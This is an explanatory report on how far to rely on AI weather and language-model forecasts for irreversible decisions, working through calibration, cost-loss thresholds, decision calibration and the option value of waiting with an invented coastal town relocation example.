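# How much to trust AI forecasts when the resulting actions cannot be undone

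## Why irreversible actions change what a forecast must show

An AI forecast is a machine-learning system's prediction of a future event or quantity. Weather services issue such forecasts every day. Researchers and investment firms have also built forecasters from language models, the software behind chatbots, to estimate probabilities for elections, wars and interest-rate decisions. Most users can recover from a wrong forecast. A shop that orders too many umbrellas can sell them the following month, but a government that moves a town because of a wrong forecast has no such remedy. How far to rely on AI in a case like that depends partly on how accurate the forecasts are and partly on how the decision should be made, because people who agree on a forecast's accuracy can still disagree about what to do with it.

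### Two kinds of AI forecaster

Traditional weather models calculate the next state of the atmosphere from the equations of physics. Developers instead train machine-learned models on records of past weather to reproduce how one state of the atmosphere followed another. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries, has run a model of this type, AIFS, as a regular service since February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The model takes in the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours ahead. For longer forecasts, it uses its own prediction as the new starting point and repeats, so a ten-day forecast takes forty steps. Most of the training uses data from 1979 to 2022. This procedure does not guarantee that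 predictions are physically possible, and an earlier version sometimes predicted negative rainfall until the developers added a layer that rules it out.

ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the AI model AIFS has errors 5 to 15% lower than the physics-based model for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. AIFS is also much better at predicting the path of tropical cyclones, but it tends to underestimate their intensity, which might matter more to a coastal town than the path.

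A single run of a weather model produces one forecast, with no probability attached, so ECMWF (2025) added an ensemble of 51 slightly different forecasts. If 41 of them show winds above some dangerous speed, a forecaster can report a probability of about 80%.

Language-model forecasters take on questions that no series of measurements can settle, such as whether two countries will sign a ceasefire by June. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, from the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a language model research the question separately. Each chooses its own news searches, follows up on what it finds and gives a probability. Single runs are unstable because one copy may miss a key article and another may start from the wrong historical frequency. A supervising model therefore compares their reasoning and searches further to resolve disagreements.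 A last statistical step moves the answer away from 50%, because language models hedge, often giving something like 60% when the true probability is 85%.

Systems of this general design now score about as well as "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, on the public test ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found no significant gap between professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots.

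### What a forecasting score measures

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as predicted, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. Calibration can be judged only over many forecasts. A single outcome cannot confirm or refute a forecast of 80%, because either result was possible under that forecast.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80%:

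- if the event happens, (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- if it does not, (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Perfect foresight earns a Brier score of 0, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25 (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). Even the best human forecasters are far from perfect. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, compares the typical superforecaster's result on ForecastBench to that of someone who gives 68.9% to a list of events that all happen and 31.1% to a list of events that all don't. That person's Brier score would be about 0.10, which is much better than guesswork but still leaves plenty of room for a confident forecast to be wrong.

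A base rate is how often events of a given kind happen. One ForecastBench question was whether the Philippines would see more riots over a coming period than its recent 30-day average. A sensible forecaster would start by checking how often that had happened before. Choosing the kind of event takes judgment. For example, sea walls in general, sea walls of a certain age and sea walls on a certain coast may all have different failure rates.

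Calibration is also not enough, because a forecaster can be calibrated by giving every case the base rate. Suppose that 20 out of 100 coastal towns will lose their sea defences, and a forecaster gives every town a 20% chance. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.16, better than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%, but the forecasts do not show which towns to move. Useful forecasts must also distinguish the towns that will lose their defences from those that will not, and a good average score does not by itself show that they have done so in any particular case.

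### Why one draw is different from many

Most organisations that use forecasts make the same sort of choice repeatedly. A retailer that acts on 100 unrelated forecasts, each with an 80% chance of being right, should expect 20 to be wrong. More than 95% of the time, the number wrong will be between 12 and 28, so the retailer can budget for the errors. This is an example of the law of large numbers, by which the average outcome of many independent trials settles close to the expected one.

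The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* presents this as one of the standard arguments for choosing by averages, together with an obvious objection. People decide where to live or whom to marry a few times at most, so it is not clear why the behaviour of long runs should guide them. (There are other arguments for choosing by averages that do not need repetition.)

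A second benefit of repetition is that people can learn to correct for a faulty forecaster. If only half of the retailer's 80% forecasts come true, its managers will notice within a season and start to discount them. A town that relocates because of a forecast gets neither benefit, since it moves only once and discovers any fault in the forecaster after moving.

This changes what evidence is needed before acting on the forecast. A good average record is nearly enough for the retailer, because it will get the average result over many forecasts. The town needs some reason to think that this forecast about the sea wall resembles the cases in which the forecaster did well. That is harder to establish, and a score over hundreds of questions about sport, prices and elections may be little evidence of it.

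A national government with 100 towns to consider is in the retailer's position only if the forecast errors are independent. If one model supplies all 100 forecasts and misjudges how a common type of wall ages, it will be wrong about many towns at once, and the government will be much closer to relying on one forecast than on 100 independent ones.

### What counts as irreversible

In this report, an action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would mean sacrificing about as much as was originally at stake. This definition is a matter of degree because every action is irreversible in the literal sense, and what matters in practice is how much people must sacrifice to reverse it. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, illustrates the literal sense with a person who plays tennis instead of working and cannot get the afternoon back.

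Economists often use "irreversible" more narrowly, to describe sunk costs. An investor who buys a bond can sell it again, but a company cannot recover what it spent on advertising. Sunstein also describes a sense of the word that money does not capture well. When people call the loss of a species or a wild place irreversible, they often mean that what was lost was unique and that no payment can replace it. Residents of an old town may feel the same way about leaving it.

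Inaction can be irreversible too, so none of this is a case for leaving things alone. If a town stays where it is and the sea destroys it, no later decision can bring it back. In climate policy, Sunstein finds permanent losses on both sides. Delay lets greenhouse gases build up that will stay in the atmosphere for centuries, while early action commits capital that nobody can recover and may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has permanent risks of its own. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006), an earlier article, also warns that regulation may itself cause irreversible harm. Whether to act therefore depends on how large and how likely the permanent losses are on each side, which a forecast can help estimate.

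### Ordinary risk and deep uncertainty

A roulette player faces ordinary risk: the outcome is unknown but the odds are not. Many long-range public decisions lack even agreed odds. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research organisation, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, one or more of three things:

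- the right model of how the system works
- the probabilities of the important variables
- how to value the possible outcomes

Engineers may disagree about how storms weaken a sea wall's foundations. Even if they settle that, they may not know how often the largest storms will come. Residents may also disagree about whether definitely having to move is worse than risking a flood.

An AI forecast supplies a probability, which can make the problem look like a bet with known odds and stakes when it isn't. A forecast of 80% looks the same whether engineers understand the wall thoroughly or have no agreed account of it. It also doesn't measure how much residents value their town.

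### An invented town

Suppose a coastal town can relocate permanently at a cost of 40. If the town stays, it loses 100 if its sea defences fail within ten years and nothing if they hold.

| | Defences fail within ten years | Defences hold |
|---|---|---|
| Town relocates | 40 | 40 |
| Town stays | 100 | 0 |

An AI forecast gives an 80% probability that a town's defences will fail, while the base rate for defences of this kind is 20%. The town cannot undo either mistake, whether it abandons a site that would have been safe or stays on one that was not. The table puts every loss on a single scale, which requires residents to have agreed on values, and in a real town they may well not have.

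Which probability should the council use? It depends on how far the council trusts the forecast. Let the trust weight, w, be the probability it gives to the forecast's number being right. With the remaining probability, 1 − w, the forecast is uninformative and the base rate applies. The probability to act on is then

p = 0.8w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.6w

A council that doesn't trust the forecast at all (w = 0) uses 20%, one that trusts it completely (w = 1) uses 80%, and one that gives it half weight (w = 0.5) uses 50%. The trust weight is separate from the forecaster's own confidence. A forecaster may be 80% sure that the wall will fail while the council is only half sure that the forecaster can judge walls.

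The trust weight also serves a different purpose from the statistical correction in Bridgewater's system, so both adjustments can be right at once. The correction moves answers away from 50% because language models hedge too much across many questions. The trust weight moves an answer towards the base rate because the council doubts that the forecaster's general record applies to the council's case.

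The formula allows for a useless forecast but not a misleading one, such as a forecast that points to failure most strongly at the sites that are in fact safest. In that case the right probability could fall below 20%, and no value of w would produce it. The formula still shows the central difficulty, which is that the council has to find w somewhere else because the forecaster supplies only the 80%.

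### Four views, and the facts that divide them

One view is that the council should act on the probability it has, weighing each loss by its likelihood and choosing the option with the smaller expected loss. Another is that it should delay the permanent step where it can while better evidence comes in. Planners who work on deep uncertainty recommend relying less on any single probability and looking for a robust plan, meaning one that performs acceptably across many possible futures. A fourth view, with roots in computer science, is that the council should use the forecast but seek a worst-case guarantee, which is a proven limit on how badly its decision rule can perform however wrong the forecast is.

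Some of the disagreement between these views is about principle, but much of it is about facts that affect the size of w. Forecasting tests mostly measure how well a model predicts whether something will happen, while a council often needs to know what will happen if it takes a certain step. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) treats it as still unproven that skill at the first carries over to the second. A model trained on past storms also may or may not cope with storms larger than any in its records. If five AI models all give 80%, the council must judge whether it has five pieces of evidence or one piece repeated. It may hope that its own engineers would catch a bad forecast, and experiments can test whether they would. Some institutions have already acted on AI output, so there are also results to examine.

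## The case for acting on the stated probability

The simplest of the four views is that the council should choose the option with the smaller expected loss. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, calls this approach, expected utility theory, the prevailing standard for rational choice, though it has rivals. AI can help a council list its options and estimate how likely each outcome is, but it is less helpful in judging how much the outcomes matter. Villiger argues that people cannot know in advance what some life-changing choices will be worth to them, and that AI cannot tell them because the relevant data do not exist. Leaving a home town for good may be such a choice. The council therefore has to assign its own values to the losses before it can use a forecast.

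### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists use a version of this approach for yes-or-no decisions. One example in Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, is a regional governor who must decide whether to evacuate a coastal city before a possible hurricane. Evacuating costs C. Staying costs L if the hurricane comes and nothing if it doesn't. If the probability of the hurricane is p, then:

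- evacuating costs C whatever happens
- staying costs pL on average

The governor should evacuate when pL is greater than C, which is the same as

p > C/L

If evacuating a city costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, the rule is to evacuate when the probability of disaster is above 10%. A governor who follows this rule will evacuate many cities that turn out to be fine. Palmer and Richardson include human suffering in the loss, but the governor must be able to express that suffering as a number.

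Acting is justified when the forecast probability exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025) applies this rule to crews who clear ice from power lines. If a crew costs $50,000 and $400,000 is at stake, the threshold is 12.5% when de-icing prevents the whole loss and 25% when it prevents half. The expected cost was $69,064 when relying on the base rate and $51,913 when acting on the AI forecasts, a saving about 57% as large as perfect foresight would have achieved.

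### The town with two choices

Suppose for now that the council of the invented town must choose now between relocating and staying. Relocating costs 40 and prevents a loss of 100, so the probability threshold for relocating is 0.4. The probability to act on is 0.2 + 0.6w, where w is the trust weight, which exceeds 0.4 when w is above one third.

| Trust weight | Probability of failure | Expected loss if the town stays | Loss if it relocates |
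|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20 | 40 |
| 1/3 | 40% | 40 | 40 |
| 1/2 | 50% | 50 | 40 |
| 1 | 80% | 80 | 40 |

It can make sense for a council to move a town permanently because of a forecast it thinks is probably useless, since the two possible mistakes differ in size. Ignoring a correct forecast raises the expected loss by 40, from 40 to 80, while following a useless one raises it by only 20, from 20 to 40. The council should therefore follow the forecast unless it thinks the forecast is more than twice as likely to be useless as correct.

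### Why high stakes do not justify a discount

On the expected-value view, the 40 in the table already accounts for the move being permanent, so the council should not also lower the 80% for that reason, as many people would want to. Halving the probability of failure has the same effect on the decision as doubling the 40. If the council thinks abandoning the old town is twice as bad as it first said, it should change the 40 to 80, where residents can see the figure and argue about it. Otherwise, it has no reason to adjust either number.

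Discounting the forecast is also not obviously cautious. Lowering the probability that the wall will fail raises the probability that it will hold, and overstating that probability is dangerous for the people living behind it. If a flood would kill many residents, so that the loss were 400 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to 10%, and the council should relocate even if it relied only on the base rate.

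People seem to adjust their thresholds in this way without any theory. At a live event run by Rodwell, Hammond and colleagues (2020), participants generally chose lower probability thresholds for leaving a campsite than for going to the beach. They could use the same kind of forecast for both decisions and set the threshold according to the consequences.

Another argument is mathematical, and *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) states it as a theorem. When a calibrated forecaster gives 80%, the event happens in 80% of cases, so the average loss is 80 from staying and 40 from relocating. Anyone who treats these forecasts as 30% will stay, and will lose an extra 40 on average. The same reasoning applies at every other probability, so no rule based on the forecast alone can beat taking it at face value. A council with further information, such as an engineer's inspection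 of the wall, may do better.

### Doubt about the forecaster and dislike of risk

The theorem assumes a calibrated forecaster. If the council doubts that its forecaster is calibrated, it can legitimately adjust the stated probability, for example by applying the trust weight w. High stakes justify spending more to find out what w should be, but they do not lower w.

If there is a long record of forecasts and outcomes, the council can use that instead. Rodwell and colleagues' rule is to act when the frequency of the event after similar forecasts exceeds C/L. This method can correct for misleading forecasts, which the trust weight cannot do. But a ten-year forecast about a sea wall may take ten years to check.

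A decision-maker's dislike of risk belongs in the values it assigns to outcomes. Suppose the council gives large losses more than proportionate weight by squaring every loss. Relocating then counts as 1,600 and a flood as 10,000, so the threshold for relocating drops to 16%. That is below the base rate, so the council should relocate even if it doesn't trust the forecast at all. Risk aversion favours the drastic step here because relocating brings a known loss, while staying risks a larger one.

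Some decision-makers care less about average results than about having a high probability of avoiding a bad one. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) shows that these decision-makers can base their choice on a prediction set, a list of outcomes that contains the true one with at least some chosen probability. Conformal prediction builds such sets from a forecaster's performance on past cases. The decision-maker then picks the action whose worst result, among the outcomes in the set, is least bad.

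In a simplified version for one town, suppose the council wants 90% certainty. If the probability of failure is 5%, the prediction set contains only "defences hold", and the town stays. At 15%, the set includes both outcomes. The worst loss from staying is then 100 and the worst loss from relocating is 40, so the town moves. The threshold for relocating has fallen from 40% to 10%. However, it would be 10% even if the loss from relocating were 99, which seems hard to defend. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that prediction sets carry no quantitative assessment of risk, so the council gives that up by using them.

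### Right on average and wrong where it matters

Suppose again that 20 of 100 towns will lose their sea defences. A forecaster gives 20 of the towns an 80% chance of failure and the other 80 a 5% chance, so the average forecast is 20%, which is correct. But only 6 of the 20 high-risk towns lose their defences, along with 14 of the others. Relocating the 20 high-risk towns costs 800, while leaving them alone would have cost 600, so a government would do better to ignore the forecasts even though they are right on average.

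A full calibration check would expose the problem, because only 30% of the events forecast at 80% happened. But that check needs many outcomes at each stated probability, and there may be few at the high probabilities that lead to action. Summary scores can also miss the problem. Palmer and Richardson explain that a standard form of the Brier score averages a forecast's value over every threshold from 0 to 1, whereas the town has only one threshold. In *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026), AI weather models struggled to provide value for rain and wind decisions with thresholds below 1%, where cheap precautions against disasters would fall.

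*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared an AI weather model with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The two performed similarly on standard tests of 15-day temperature forecasts. The paper then simulated farmers deciding whether to protect crops from frost. Using the AI model cut costs by up to 15% for crops that die only in severe cold, but raised them by up to 11% for more delicate crops. The standard tests did not show that the better model depended on the crop.

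Language models have a related weakness. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had models forecast quantities in simulated worlds taken from a strategy game. More capable models had better Brier scores on yes-or-no questions but, at long range, worse forecasts of the full range of outcomes. The upper end of their forecasts extended rapid growth too far, which made the forecasts badly wrong when the growth stopped. The same pattern appeared in data on measles, house prices and hyperinflation. One model's response about Brazilian prices in the 1980s included the possibility that a currency reform might stabilise them, but its forecast still followed the trend, and its central estimate was about seven million times too high. Telling the models what the data represented fixed the problem for COVID-19 but not for hyperinflation. Rapid growth is the kind of trend that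 might push a government into drastic action, so errors in forecasting it would be harmful.

Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, found that standard recalibration, which uses the whole record, can make forecasts look right overall while leaving those of extreme events wrong. They instead recalibrate separately within each range of outcomes that matters to the user. This made forecasts of negative electricity prices much more reliable, but it requires enough past cases in each range, and there are few for disasters.

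### Decision calibration

A council needs a forecaster that is accurate enough for the decisions it faces, not one that is right in every respect. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced this weaker standard, called decision calibration. One of the paper's tests used a model that identifies skin diseases from photographs with about 90% accuracy. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat would generally have suffered much larger losses than the model's probabilities implied. After the researchers recalibrated the model for decisions, the expected and actual losses almost matched.

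For a choice between relocating and staying, the standard requires two averages to be right. Among towns with forecasts above 40%, the average forecast must equal the share that fail, and the same must hold among towns below 40%. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, proved that this is enough to make following the forecasts the best policy even for a pessimist. Suppose a government knows that both averages are right and fears the worst about everything else. Perhaps the towns given 90% are actually safer than those given 50%. The argument then runs as follows:

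1. If the government follows the forecasts, every town above 40% relocates at a cost of 40. Towns below 40% stay, and their average loss is 100 times their failure rate, which the guarantee fixes. Mixing up the risks within either group changes which towns suffer, but leaves the average loss the same. The government therefore knows its average loss in advance.
2. Suppose it follows some other rule, such as relocating only above 60%. For all the government knows, every forecast is exactly right. In that case a town at 50% stays and loses 50 on average, when it could have moved for 40.
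3. Any other rule therefore has a worst case at least as bad as the known loss from following the forecasts.

If the government knows only that the forecasts' overall average is right, the best policy for a pessimist is to ignore the individual forecasts and use the base rate, which for these towns means staying. Between the two cases, the government can sort forecasts into bands and replace each forecast with the failure rate in its band. In the example of the 100 towns, this would turn 80% into 30%, and all of the towns would stay.

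These results concern average losses over many cases, and Zhao and colleagues warn against reading them as guarantees about individual decisions. A council deciding whether to move a town makes that decision only once. It can still argue that it has to act on some probability, and that a decision-calibrated forecaster's number is a better starting point than one it has adjusted because it is nervous.

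### The danger of ignoring good forecasts

In July 2026 Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that institutions may well trust AI forecasts too little rather than too much. Governments already adopt policies that hardly any expert supports, and it is unclear why adding one more expert would change that just because it is a machine. Alexander also sees well-informed people repeat false claims that they could have checked with an AI in moments. These are one writer's impressions, but they are more persuasive because Alexander admits to discounting AI forecasts too. When two AI forecasters gave very low odds on a US-China AI treaty that Alexander's own movement was working towards, Alexander decided that the question was outside what they were good at.

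That may have been correct, but anyone who dislikes a forecast can use the same excuse. Alexander in effect chose a low trust weight after seeing the number. A council could guard against this by deciding on the trust weight w, and the reasons for it, before asking for the forecast.

### When models disagree

A common objection is that a single probability hides disagreement. If one model of the sea wall gives a 90% chance of failure and another gives 30%, a reader who sees only the average of 60% can't tell that neither model gave that figure.

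The expected-value reply is that the council should average over the models, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. The trust weight already does this for the forecast and the base rate. Council members may not need to agree on the weights to agree to relocate. With models at 90% and 30%, the average stays above the 40% threshold as long as they give the optimistic model less than five sixths of the weight.

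Averaging has limits, however. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) shows that the same set of calibrated forecasts can be consistent with many different true probabilities. Suppose two engineers each raise their estimate of the probability of failure from the base rate of 20% to 40%. If they relied on the same evidence, the combined probability is still 40%. If their evidence was independent, it is about 64%, but a simple average still gives 40%.

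Averaging can also improve accuracy while making the decision worse. Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, asked an AI service for the probability of the same event in two equivalent ways and got 84% and 97%. The true figure was about 69%. In their test, a wrong answer carried a loss of 1 and declining to answer a loss of 0.1, so answering made sense only at 90% or above. Someone who saw the 84% would decline and lose 0.1, while someone who saw the 97% or the 90.5% average would answer and have an expected loss of about 0.31. Picking one of the two numbers at random would give a worse expected Brier score than averaging them, but a smaller expected loss of about 0.2.

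The reply also depends on the council being able to list the plausible models and weight them at least roughly. Under deep uncertainty it may be unable to do either, and an average over the available models could leave out the correct one.

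## The case for waiting and keeping options open

So far the council has had to choose immediately between relocating and staying. Often it could also delay the move while engineers learn more. With this third option, the council still picks the course with the smallest expected loss and has no reason to adjust the forecast's 80%. Waiting can help even when nobody can assign probabilities to the rival models. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on environmental cost-benefit analysis, points out that a delay may reveal those probabilities.

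### Why a positive net benefit is not enough

The usual rule in cost-benefit analysis is to go ahead with a project if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) showed that this rule can approve too many projects when their environmental costs are uncertain. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Both results apply when nobody can undo the project and better information will come later.

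The simplest version of the argument for waiting has two periods. A planner who acts in the first period cannot undo the action in the second, but one who waits can still act then, after learning what the project is worth.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives an example in which a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chances. Acting now gives an expected payoff of 2 and a net benefit of 1, so the project should go ahead under the usual rule. A planner who waits to learn the payoff will invest only if it is 4, gaining 3 half the time and losing nothing otherwise, or 1.5 on average. The gain arrives a period later, but waiting is still better as long as the planner values a gain in the second period at more than two thirds of the same gain now.

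The general argument has three steps:

1. Acting now is worth the same whether or not information arrives later, because the planner can no longer use it.
2. A planner who holds off and learns the truth can choose the better option in each case. Without learning, the planner must make one choice to cover every case.
3. Choosing case by case can never be worse on average, because the planner is free to ignore the news. In symbols, E[max(A, B)] ≥ max(E[A], E[B]), where A and B are the values of the two options and E is the average.

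The prospect of learning more can raise the value of waiting, but never the value of taking an irreversible action now. An action with a net benefit only slightly above zero may therefore not be worth taking yet.

The correction can matter even when the irreversible option looks much better. In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) worked through a partly hypothetical case about a wild relative of corn in the mountains of Mexico, which breeders might use to develop a perennial crop. They assumed only a 25% chance that preserving its habitat would bring any benefit. The expected future benefits were $3.1 billion from developing the land and $0.8 billion from preserving it. Even so, a planner should wait unless development was also ahead by more than $328 million in the first period. A planner who ignored the chance to learn would develop if it was ahead by any amount.

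The case for waiting does not rule out irreversible actions. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher as saying that irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting, and that the planner then weighs the reduced benefits against the costs as usual.

### The town with three choices

Suppose the council of the invented town can wait a year at a cost of 5, perhaps spent on temporary flood barriers. At the end of the year it will know whether the defences will fail within the ten-year period. If they will, there is a 10% chance that they fail during that first year, before the council can move anyone.

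- If the defences are going to hold, the council finds this out and stays. It has lost only the 5.
- If the defences are going to fail, there is a 10% chance of losing 100 and a 90% chance of relocating in time for 40. That averages 10 + 36 = 46, on top of the 5.

If the probability of failure is p, the expected loss from waiting is therefore 5 + 46p.

Waiting is better than staying when 5 + 46p < 100p, or when p is above 5/54 (about 9%). It is better than relocating now when 5 + 46p < 40, or when p is below 35/46 (about 76%). Since p = 0.2 + 0.6w, where w is the trust weight, p reaches 76% when w is about 0.93.

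| Trust weight | Probability of failure | Loss if the town stays | Loss if it relocates now | Loss if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20 | 40 | 14.2 |
| 1/3 | 40% | 40 | 40 | 23.4 |
| 1/2 | 50% | 50 | 40 | 28 |
| 0.93 | 76% | 76 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 80% | 80 | 40 | 41.8 |

With only two choices, the council had reason to relocate once its trust weight passed one third. Now that it can also pay 5 to find out about the wall, it has reason to relocate right away only if it is almost certain that the forecaster's number is right. Even a council that doesn't trust the forecast at all should pay to find out, because that is better than committing to stay.

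These results depend heavily on the chance of disaster during the wait. If defences that are going to fail have a 30% chance of failing in that year, the average loss in that case is 30 + 28 = 58, and the average loss from waiting is 5 + 58p. The council should then relocate at once if p is above about 60%, which requires a trust weight of about 0.67. If there is no chance of failure during the year, the average loss from waiting is 5 + 40p, and waiting is better than relocating until p reaches 87.5%. The forecast probability is only 80%, so the council should wait even if it fully trusts the forecast.

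The AI forecast in this example gives the risk over ten years without separating out the first year. A council needs the first-year figure to decide whether to wait, and should ask for it.

### Measuring the value of waiting

Quasi-option value is the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action. Traeger defines it by comparing two decision-makers who both delay, only one of whom learns anything while waiting.

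For the council that gives the forecast half weight, p is 50%. If it waits but learns only whether the wall survived the year, its best course is then to relocate at the end of the year. Its expected loss is 5 for waiting, plus 5 from the 5% chance of losing 100, plus 38 from the 95% chance of paying 40, for a total of 48. With learning, the expected loss is 28, so the quasi-option value is 20. All of it comes from the half of cases in which the wall is going to hold and the council avoids an unnecessary move.

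*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* explains that this problem is common in business because firms can rarely recover what they invest but can often invest later. Investment economists use a measure related to quasi-option value, called the Dixit-Pindyck option value after Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. It is the value of the best choice when the decision-maker can wait and learn, minus the value of the best choice when it must decide now or never. For the same council, this is 40 − 28 = 12, which is 8 less than the quasi-option value because the council would lose 8 by delaying the move and learning nothing.

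The council should wait if the Dixit-Pindyck value is above zero, but a positive quasi-option value justifies waiting only if it exceeds the loss from delaying without learning. At full trust, for example, waiting costs 49.8 without learning and 41.8 with it, so the quasi-option value is 8. Delaying without learning costs 9.8 more than moving now, so the council should relocate now and the Dixit-Pindyck value is zero.

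Information also has a value in the decision as a whole, which is how much the council's best plan improves when it can expect to learn. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) showed that this value sets a bound on quasi-option value, and the 1989 paper by Fisher and Hanemann makes clear that it is a lower bound. In the town, quasi-option value is 20 and the value of information is 12 at half trust, and they are 8 and 0 at full trust. They differ because quasi-option value assumes that the council waits, whereas a council that fully trusts the forecast would have moved before the results came in. Such a council should therefore not treat the 8 as a sum worth paying for a study.

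*Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) describes the correction as a shadow tax, an imaginary charge on acting now that would lead someone who ignores what could be learned by waiting to the right decision. The charge is the expected loss in the cases where the decision-maker would later want to undo the action. For the town, it is 40 multiplied by the chance that the wall would have held. At half trust, this adds 20 to the cost of moving now and brings it to 60, more than the 48 for an uninformed delay. At full trust, it adds 8, and moving now costs 48, still less than the 49.8 for delay.

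A council that has worked out the expected loss from all three options can decide without these figures. The OECD chapter quotes Freeman and colleagues' warning that quasi-option value is not a separate benefit to add to the others. The expected loss of 28 for waiting already reflects the gain from learning, so subtracting a further 20 would count that gain twice.

The council also has no standard allowance to borrow from elsewhere. The OECD found few estimates, and they differ widely. In a study of forests in Costa Rica, quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than valuing the forests properly. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, 158 people valued a year's chance to learn more at over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

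### When waiting teaches too little

Waiting has no quasi-option value if the council will know no more in a year than it does today. The example is at the opposite extreme, where a year of study establishes what will happen over ten years. Real studies usually fall somewhere in between.

Suppose the study gives the right answer with probability a, whether or not the wall is going to fail, and the council follows it. At half trust:

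- if the wall is going to fail, the council loses 100 in the 10% of cases where it fails during the year. In the other 90%, it pays 40 if the study is right and loses 100 if the study is wrong
- if the wall is going to hold, the council pays 40 for an unnecessary move if the study is wrong

Averaging these and adding the 5 for waiting gives an expected loss of 75 − 47a, which is below 40 only if a is above about 74%. A council that is undecided about the forecast should therefore wait for a study with an 80% chance of being right, but not for one with a 67% chance.

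Sometimes the only way to learn is to act. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. Fisher and Hanemann accept in their 1985 paper that the prospect of learning then strengthens the case for acting now, but they add that the important question is how much action is needed. If a few wells provide most of the information, the prospect of learning is a reason to drill a few wells but little reason to develop the whole field.

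The town has both kinds of uncertainty. Engineers can study the wall without moving anyone, but residents may not know how they will feel about living elsewhere until some of them have tried it. The council could keep the larger decision open and help a few willing households move early.

### When delay is also irreversible

As in climate policy, waiting keeps one of the town's options open but may eliminate another. The council can account for this by including the losses from both acting and waiting in its calculation, which is why the 10% matters so much.

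Waiting a year also risks losing the chance to relocate, since a developer might buy the new site or the national government might withdraw its funding. Suppose that at half trust there is a chance q that, by the end of the year, the council can no longer relocate. In the 45% of cases where the wall is doomed but has survived so far, being unable to relocate raises the loss from 40 to 100, so the expected loss from waiting becomes 28 + 27q. If q is above about 44%, the council should move now, even though it would learn everything it wants to know about the wall from a year's study.

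Arguments for waiting do not automatically favour inaction, and some well-known rules favour early action. Gollier and Treich write in *Precautionary principle* that the principle, which appears in international treaties, suggests that the prospect of scientific progress should not justify delaying preventive measures. They also warn that interested parties may exploit a lack of evidence for their own ends. A property owner in the old town may want another study for reasons unrelated to the wall.

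### Choices of degree

The two-period result applies to all-or-nothing actions. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) proves a stronger version for these actions, in which a planner who would wait when expecting poor information would also wait when expecting better information. Many real choices are about how much to do, and for those the results are mixed.

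In one of Epstein's examples, a planner can gradually turn farmland into roads but cannot turn the roads back into farmland. The more the planner expects to learn, the less land they should pave at first. This tendency for expected learning to favour the more flexible choice is called the irreversibility effect.

Another example is Epstein's model of a person who decides how much to save before learning what return the savings will earn. Expecting better information about the return can lead the person to save either more or less. Money spent now is gone, so the person may save more to keep options open until the information arrives. But the information will also help the person invest more wisely and be better off later, which is a reason to spend more today.

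A firm may also have to order machinery before it learns what price its product will fetch, and hire workers once it knows. Epstein found that the prospect of better information could lead the firm to order more machinery or less.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the firm is not really an exception. If workers can easily replace machines, a firm with few machines can still produce a wide range of quantities, so a small order is the flexible choice. If workers can't easily replace machines, a large order is the flexible choice. In both cases, the prospect of learning moves the firm towards flexibility. Narain and colleagues do accept the saver as an exception, and they use simulations to trace it to a strong wish to keep spending steady from one period to the next, not to a dislike of risk. The only other exception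 they accept involves benefits of an unusual mathematical shape. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* adds that the effect holds if information is worth more to people who have more flexibility.

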